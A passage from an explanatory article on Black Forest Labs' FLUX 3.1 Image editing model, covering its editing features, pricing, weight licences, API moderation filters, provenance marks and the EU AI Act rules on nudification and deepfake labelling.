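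For local edits, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image* says that everything the user didn't touch "stays exactly where it was". This describes position, which is easier to preserve than exact pixel values. A box covers more than the object in it. A round clock that just fits its box fills 79% of the area, and the model may redraw the wall in the other 21%. A mask can follow the clock's outline and exclude the wall.

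To move an object, the model has to draw it in its new place and invent whatever was behind it in the old one, so the format has separate fields for the source and the target. Overlapping boxes don't show which object is in front, so the user has to describe that in words.

### Asking for an exact color

A hex code specifies a color with six characters, two each for red, green and blue. In BFL's example, the input image shows pink house fronts behind branches with red berries, and the prompt is "Change the color of the building in the background to #0f0787". This code sets red to 15, green to 7 and blue to 135, each out of 255. In the result, the houses are deep blue and the branches look the same.

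BFL introduced support for hex codes with FLUX.2, mainly so that companies could match their brand colors. Hex codes are harder for a network than color names because a single character can change the color drastically. Replacing the first 0 in BFL's code with f raises the red from 15 to 255 and turns the dark blue into a vivid pink.

An "exact" color has no simple meaning in a photograph, because the camera records the color of a surface multiplied by the color of the light on it. Suppose evening sun reaches the blue houses with full strength in red, 85% in green and 60% in blue. A wall painted in #0f0787, which is 15 red, 7 green and 135 blue, would then appear as roughly 15, 6 and 81, which is much darker and less blue. (The calculation ignores the curve that image files use to store brightness.) Parts of the wall in shadow would be darker still. If the model gave every pixel the exact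 code, the houses would lose all their shading.

The model therefore has to treat the code as the color of the paint and work out how that paint would look in the scene. Two good models could produce different colors, and a retailer who checks the result with a color picker may find that no pixel matches the code. That check is fair for a flat logo or a plain background, where lighting doesn't affect the color. *BBQ-to-Image* reports better color accuracy than earlier models but does not claim an exact match. A retailer with strict brand rules would benefit from photographing one garment in the right color and comparing it with the model's version under the same light.

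### Combining several references

Reference images show the model things that are hard to describe, such as a particular face or the pattern on a shirt. Earlier systems needed extra training for each new subject. *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX.1 Kontext for generating and alterating images* traces this history from Textual Inversion (2022), which learned a numerical representation of a character, to DreamBooth (2023), which trained the whole model further on a few pictures. With current FLUX models, users only need to send the pictures with the request.

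BFL has not published a limit on reference images for FLUX 3.1 Image. Ten is a reasonable guess, since its predecessor, FLUX 3 Image, accepts up to ten and a lower limit would be a step back. Klein also accepts up to ten, while FLUX.2 [pro] accepted eight through the API and ten in BFL's web playground.

The prompt has to specify what each picture is for. Black Forest Labs' *Multi image compositing*, a guide to FLUX.2, gives an example in which the prompt is to fill the bathtub from image 1 with the coffee from image 2, then put the person from image 3 in it. Without the numbers, the prompt would not specify which picture supplies the setting and which supplies only a texture.

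The numbering of reference images can cause mistakes when a developer moves to a newer model. The first picture is "image 1" in FLUX.2's guide but `ref_image_0` in CodeReport Global's examples for FLUX 3 Image. A developer who changes "image 1" to `ref_image_1` would point the model at the second picture.

References can blend because the model attends to the tokens of all of them together. It can combine one person's hair with another's jaw, especially if the two look alike. Clear numbering and a separate box for each person reduce the risk. CodeReport Global recommends starting with a single reference and checking that the model preserves the rest of the picture before adding more.

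A single photograph also leaves out a lot. If the reference shows a floor lamp from the front and the new scene shows it from the side, the model has to generate the side without a reference. Even the front may lack small details. A logo 20 pixels wide in the reference is only slightly wider than one token, so the model has very few numbers to reproduce its lettering from. Adding a close-up of the logo as a second reference would help more than a longer description.

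Matching the reference exactly can also make an object look out of place in the scene. A white lamp from a studio photograph should look slightly orange in a room with warm evening light. The model has to tint the lamp enough that it doesn't look pasted in, but not so much that the product looks like a different color.

### Changing the words on a sign

To change text in a photograph, the user supplies the picture and the new wording, and the model draws the new words in the style of the old ones. Faisal expects people to try this feature of FLUX 3.1 Image first. BFL had already improved text edits in the October update to FLUX 3 Image.

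In an example from FLUX.1 Fill, the user masks the film title "KILL BILL", and the model changes it to "FLUX PILL". The old title contains only the letters K, I, L and B, so the model can copy the I and the L but has to design an F, a U, an X and a P in the same style. It works from visual features such as stroke thickness rather than a font file, so two copies of the same new letter can come out slightly different.

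The example is also easy because both titles have nine characters, including the space. A translation is often longer or shorter than the original. The English "Exit" has four letters and the German "Ausgang" has seven, so the model has to make the letters narrower or smaller, or extend the text into an area that the mask may protect. Masking the whole sign instead of just the old word leaves room to keep the lettering the same size.

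Editing a neon sign poses the same problem as the flamingo in the pool, because the sign's light spreads. If the mask covers only the letters, a wet street below may still reflect the old word.

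## Price, licences and safeguards

A 1 MP picture from FLUX 3.1 Image costs 1.5 cents in fast mode and 3 cents in quality mode. Black Forest Labs charges the same for an edit as for a new picture and nothing extra for input images, although an edit with several references gives the network several times as many tokens to process as a picture made from text alone.

The table compares these prices with those of BFL's other models. The FLUX.2 prices come from *Welcome to the forest*, a BFL help page from June 2026, and may have changed since.

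| Model | Generation, 1 MP | Editing, 1 MP |
| - | - | - |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | $0.009 | $0.009 |
| FLUX 3.1 Image, fast | $0.015 | $0.015 |
| FLUX 3.1 Image, quality | $0.030 | $0.030 |
| FLUX.2 [pro] | $0.030 | $0.045 |
| FLUX 3 Image, through Runware | $0.048 | $0.048 |
| FLUX.2 [flex] | $0.050 | $0.100 |

Runware resells access to many companies' models, so its price for FLUX 3 Image may differ from BFL's own. If the two prices are close, quality mode costs about 38% less than the model it replaces, and fast mode 69% less. Masked edits are also much cheaper than before. FLUX.1 Fill [pro], the older masking tool, cost 5 cents per picture in June, more than three times the price of fast mode.

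Faisal reports a launch promotion that cuts prices by half from 3 to 17 December, then by a quarter until 31 December. He got the release date of FLUX 3 Image wrong, so he is not a reliable enough source to budget on. A developer can probably check the discount with a single request, because the API's reply for FLUX 3 Image includes the cost of each request. Faisal also writes that BFL has announced no free tier, but BFL's launch post links to Image Studio with the words "Try it free", so the web tool evidently allows some free use. API customers pay with credits worth one cent each.

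### Larger pictures

BFL's launch post gives prices only for 1 MP pictures, so the prices below for 4 MP and 16 MP pictures are estimates. For FLUX 3 Image, Runware charges 10 cents for a 4 MP picture and 60.7 cents for a 16 MP picture, or 2.1 and 12.6 times the 1 MP price. The lower figure in each range is what a picture would cost if BFL kept those ratios for FLUX 3.1. The higher figure is what it would cost if the price rose in proportion to the number of pixels.

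| Size | Fast mode | Quality mode |
| - | - | - |
| 1 MP (published) | $0.015 | $0.030 |
| 4 MP (estimate) | $0.03–0.06 | $0.06–0.12 |
| 16 MP (estimate) | $0.19–0.24 | $0.38–0.48 |

Runware's prices work out to 4.8 cents per megapixel for a 1 MP picture, 2.5 cents for a 4 MP picture and 3.8 cents for a 16 MP picture. A fixed charge for each request could explain the fall from 1 MP to 4 MP, and the growing amount of computation that attention needs per megapixel could explain the rise from 4 MP to 16 MP. The prices may also reflect what customers will pay for 4K.

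In October, Black Forest Labs' *Pricing* priced FLUX 3 Image in tiers by resolution. A picture between two tiers is charged at the higher one, and anything above about 4 MP is charged at the 4K price. At Runware's prices, a picture of 2,500 by 2,000 pixels (5 MP) would cost about six times as much as one of 4 MP. If FLUX 3.1 uses the same tiers, a shop that wants slightly more than 4 MP could pay much less if 4 MP would do.

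The model's price advantage over rivals may also disappear at large sizes. When Google launched Nano Banana 2 in February 2026, it charged 6.7 cents for a 1K picture, 10.1 cents for 2K and 15.1 cents for 4K. FLUX 3.1 costs less than half as much at 1K in quality mode and less than a quarter as much in fast mode, but at 4K Google's launch price is lower than every estimate in the table. Google may charge differently for Nano Banana 2.1, but anyone planning thousands of 4K requests has reason to get a quote first.

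### Ten thousand catalog pictures

Suppose a retailer wants to put 10,000 product photographs on new backgrounds, at 1 MP each.

| Mode | Full price | At half price | At a quarter off |
| - | - | - | - |
| Fast | $150 | $75 | $112.50 |
| Quality | $300 | $150 | $225 |

The same job would cost $90 with Klein through BFL's API, $480 with FLUX 3 Image through Runware, and $670 with Nano Banana 2 at its launch price.

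These figures assume that every picture is usable on the first attempt. If the retailer accepts a share p of the pictures and repeats the rest until they pass, each usable picture costs the price per picture divided by p. Counting only the API price, quality mode would have to double the acceptance rate to match fast mode's cost per usable picture, which is impossible if more than half of the fast pictures already pass.

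Including the cost of checking the pictures changes the result. A person who takes ten seconds per picture and earns $20 an hour adds 5.6 cents to each attempt, more than either mode costs. This brings the cost of an attempt to 7.1 cents in fast mode and 8.6 cents in quality mode. If 75% of the fast pictures pass, about 91% of the quality pictures must pass for the two modes to cost the same per accepted picture. For plain backgrounds, the acceptance rates may well be closer than that. For labels with small print, where BFL recommends quality mode, that mode could easily be cheaper overall.

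The retailer can also run everything in fast mode and repeat only the rejects in quality mode. With 2,500 rejects, the API bill is $150 + $75 = $225. This works best when the rejects are difficult pictures, because a second attempt in fast mode would fix the merely unlucky ones at half the price.

### Who can hold the weights

BFL licenses "FLUX weights" to companies for fine-tuning (further training) but doesn't offer FLUX 3.1 Image for download. According to the launch post, customers can combine fine-tuning with the speed and precision of FLUX 3.1 on their own infrastructure, so the licences presumably include the new model's weights. Companies have to negotiate with BFL's sales team.

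BFL's other image models range from fully open to non-commercial.

| Model | Download | License for the weights |
| - | - | - |
| FLUX 3.1 Image | No | Individual contract |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Yes | FLUX Kommunity License; commercial licenses on sale |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | Yes | Non-commercial |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Yes | Non-commercial |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source license that lets anyone use, change and resell the software, including for profit. Black Forest Labs' own FLUX Kommunity License is probably narrower. The company sells commercial licenses for open weights "like FLUX 3 Image Klein", through self-service plans or custom contracts, and it would have little to sell if the free license covered every business use. A company should therefore check where free use ends before it builds Klein into a product. It should also check whether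 it may sell pictures made with a free copy and share a fine-tuned version, since licenses for AI models often treat these separately.

Paid licenses can have strict conditions too. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require customers who run a [dev] model commercially to report data such as the number of images they generate. BFL can also require them to install software that tracks this data, and its API includes an endpoint for usage reports. When the license ends, the customer must delete the model and its derivatives.

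A fine-tuned version would normally count as a derivative, so a retailer that had spent months adapting a model to its catalog would lose the adapted model if it lost the license. It could keep its training pictures and start again with another model. Apache 2.0 rights don't expire, which makes the older FLUX.2 [klein] 4B a safer base for a product that has to last, even if its pictures are worse. The [dev] terms may not match those for Klein or FLUX 3.1, but a buyer should ask about reporting and deletion before signing a license for either.

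### When to run Klein locally

BFL's API charges 0.9 cents per picture, which leaves little room to save money by running the model on one's own hardware. If a computer with an RTX 5090 costs $3,000, it would have to replace 333,000 API pictures to pay for itself, which would take about 15 days of nonstop work at four seconds each. A company that makes millions of pictures could recover the cost quickly, but one with a single catalog of 10,000 would save at most $90. Electricity adds little to the cost, but a commercial license and maintenance work could add a lot.

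Privacy is often a better reason. A fashion company may not want to send unreleased designs to an outside server, and some hospitals and public bodies have rules against it. Black Forest Labs recommends Klein to teams with such requirements. Customers who only need their data to stay in one region can still use the BFL API, which is easier and has separate addresses for processing in the EU and the United States.

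Local use also allows cheap customization. BFL released Klein's base version for fine-tuning, and common tools support LoRA training, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Each set can store one product line or drawing style, and a user can switch between sets without keeping a full copy of the model for each.

People who run Klein themselves do without the API's pixel restoration and prompt expansion, however, and they have to provide their own content filters.

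### Rules and filters in the API

Every developer who uses the API accepts Black Forest Labs' rules on how it may be used. The June 2025 version of the company's *Developer Terms of Service* made its Usage Policy part of the contract. The *FLUX API Service Terms*, revised in August 2026, govern the use of "the FLUX AI Models via the FLUX API", a phrase broad enough to include FLUX 3.1. Customers in the EU sign separate terms. According to the company's model card for FLUX.2 [dev], its policies prohibit unlawful pictures and the use of pictures to defame or abuse people.

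In September 2026, Black Forest Labs described two software checks in the API that enforce part of this. The first examines the prompt and any input picture before the model runs. If it flags something, the API rejects the request with the status `Request Moderated`. The second examines the finished picture. If the picture fails, the customer receives the status `Content Moderated` and no picture. Both replies give the reason, such as violence, sexual content or self-harm.

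Each check can catch problems the other misses. The first can stop an unlawful photograph from reaching the model, while the second can catch a result that the prompt gave no reason to expect, such as a gory picture from an ordinary request for a medieval battle.

Filters like these also block legitimate work, such as swimwear photographs that show a lot of skin or horror film storyboards that contain blood. If a filter wrongly blocked 1% of a swimwear catalog of 10,000 pictures, the shop would have to deal with 100 of them by hand. The developer can use the stated reason to decide whether to reword the request or choose another photograph. BFL has published no error rates that would let a customer predict how many pictures will be wrongly blocked.

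Developers have been able to adjust the safety strictness of at least one earlier model, FLUX.2 [flex]. Cloudflare documents its `safety_tolerance` setting, which applies to both inputs and outputs and runs from 0, the strictest, to 5, the most permissive. The developer of a children's drawing app would choose 0, while a film studio might need a higher number. Developers control the setting and are responsible for what their app's users can do with it.

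### Testing and marks

According to BFL's model card for FLUX.2 [dev], before releasing that model the company removed sexual material and known images of child abuse from the training data, with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such images. It then trained the model further to make it less able to produce abusive pictures, and had people inside and outside the company test successive versions. BFL also updated its Responsible AI Development Policy on 1 August 2026, four months before FLUX 3.1 came out.

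Outside readers can't judge from this how well FLUX 3.1 resists misuse. FLUX.2 also edits pictures, but FLUX 3.1 follows instructions more precisely and accepts masks, so a test of the older model may not cover misuse that the new one makes easier. BFL advertises swapping a person's outfit as one use, so a filter can't reject every request to change someone's clothes and has to check what the person would be wearing afterwards.

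BFL attached metadata to pictures made through the FLUX.2 API, using C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. The metadata states that an AI model made the picture, and a cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has changed the record. The metadata is stored separately from the pixels, so many websites and programs drop it when they resize a picture or save it in another format, usually without intending to hide its origin. A missing record doesn't show that a picture is a real photograph.

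A watermark hidden in the pixels survives more of this handling, and BFL's published code for FLUX.2 [dev] includes an example. Watermarks can conflict with exact pixel restoration, because a watermark spread across the whole picture imperceptibly changes pixels outside the mask. BFL would have to confine the watermark to the edited area or accept that "intact" means visually identical.

| Safeguard | Where it is documented | Does it apply to FLUX 3.1? |
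| - | - | - |
| Usage Policy | Contracts for the BFL API | Very likely, since the terms cover FLUX models in general |
| Checks on inputs and outputs | BFL API, September 2026 | Very likely, through the same API |
| Adjustable strictness | FLUX.2 [flex] | Unconfirmed |
| Safety testing before release | FLUX.2 [dev] | Likely, but without published results |
| Signed metadata | FLUX.2 API | Likely, because EU law now requires a mark |

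### How control changes with the weights

BFL sees every API request before it returns a picture. It can block a single result, close an account or improve a filter for all customers in one day, and it can respond to new kinds of abuse without anyone else's cooperation. But customers have to trust BFL with their pictures and accept its filters' mistakes.

Once someone has downloaded a model, BFL can no longer do any of this. It can publish a safer version but can't withdraw the old one from people's computers. Filtering becomes the job of whoever runs the model, and BFL can enforce its licence only to the extent that it can find and sue people who break it. Protection built into the weights during training stays in the downloaded copy, but further training can weaken it, sometimes by accident, because a network that learns a new subject can lose some of what it learned before.

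A company that licenses the weights of FLUX 3.1 falls between these cases. BFL can't see how the company uses the model, but it knows who the company is and has a contract with it. That makes deliberate abuse much less likely than with an anonymous download. A leak would still be serious, since anyone who obtained the files could run BFL's best image model without the API's filters.

This gives BFL a safety reason to keep FLUX 3.1 closed. BFL also has a commercial reason, because people who can download a model for free don't need to pay 3 cents per picture. BFL's decision to release Klein, which has many of the same abilities, suggests that revenue mattered at least as much as safety.

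### What people did with earlier models

The best-known misuse of FLUX took place within weeks of Black Forest Labs' launch. In August 2024, xAI added FLUX.1 to its Grok chatbot, and users found that it would draw almost anything. Move the Needle calls the images "sometimes controversial". They included realistic pictures of politicians in scenes that never happened and famous cartoon characters with guns. Other popular image generators then refused many such requests.

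BFL and xAI shared responsibility for those pictures. BFL had trained a model that could draw real people and protected characters, and xAI had offered it to a very large audience with few restrictions. BFL's blog lists no posts between the launch announcement on 1 August 2024 and a product release on 2 October, so the company published no response there while the pictures were in the news. In early 2026 it published a post on misuse in general, *Capable, Open, and Safe*, which presents early results of its efforts to reduce the risks.

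xAI replaced FLUX with its own image model in December 2024. The larger scandal of January 2026, in which Grok users created sexualized pictures of real women and children on a huge scale, therefore did not involve BFL's technology.

The record of open weights is worse than the Grok episode. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to imitate specific people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants targeted women. Many appeared to be intended for sexual pictures that no major developer's terms allow, which shows that a license can't prevent this kind of misuse. People had built the variants on both Stable Diffusion and FLUX models, but the totals start almost two years before FLUX existed, so FLUX's share may be small.

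### The EU rules in December 2026

FLUX 3.1 Image came out one day after the EU began to apply a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026.

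Under the compromise that negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states announced in May 2026, the ban applies to systems built to make such pictures, to general systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent them, and to anyone who uses a system to make them. The AI Act allows fines for banned practices of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

BFL doesn't sell a nudification app, so the question is whether its precautions are reasonable. BFL can cite the API's checks before and after generation. Klein is a harder case, because once someone downloads it, the only remaining safeguards are its training and license. Courts and regulators haven't yet decided whether those are enough for open weights.

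A company that builds an app on FLUX 3.1 has to ask the same question about its own product. A virtual try-on service edits the clothes in photographs of real customers, so it should expect some users to try to abuse it. BFL's filters help, but the company can't assume they satisfy its own legal duty. The company also decides what the app offers, and a service that lets people try on only the garments in its catalog is much easier to defend than one with an open text box.

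Article 50 of the AI Act also requires the provider of an image generator to mark its output in a form that software can read, so that it can be detected as artificial. The mark must be as robust as is technically feasible, so metadata alone may not be enough, because it is easily lost. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus gave generators already on the market until 2 December to comply. FLUX 3.1 was released on 3 December and gets no extra time.

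Under the Act, BFL is the provider of Image Studio. A company that sells an image app under its own name is usually the provider of that app, even if BFL's model generates the images. The company should therefore make sure that any mark BFL adds is still there after the app crops, compresses or converts the image.

Article 50 has an exception for tools that help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. Removing dust from a photograph would very likely qualify, but replacing a jacket very likely would not. Recoloring one seat in an auditorium might or might not qualify. For an app that offers all three edits, it would be simpler to mark everything.

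Organizations that publish the pictures have a separate duty to tell people when an image is a deepfake, which the Act defines as generated or altered content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would wrongly appear authentic. Since the definition includes objects, it could cover a picture of a real coat on a computer-generated model. The more faithfully the picture reproduces the coat, the more strongly a retailer could argue that it misleads nobody. A short label on the page would settle the matter and cost almost nothing. Works that are obviously artistic or satirical need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them.

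The Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. BFL keeps such documents in its Transparency Hub, along with a disclosure under a Californian law on training data. Once BFL adds a summary for FLUX 3.1, outsiders should learn more about where the model's training images came from than they can from the launch post.
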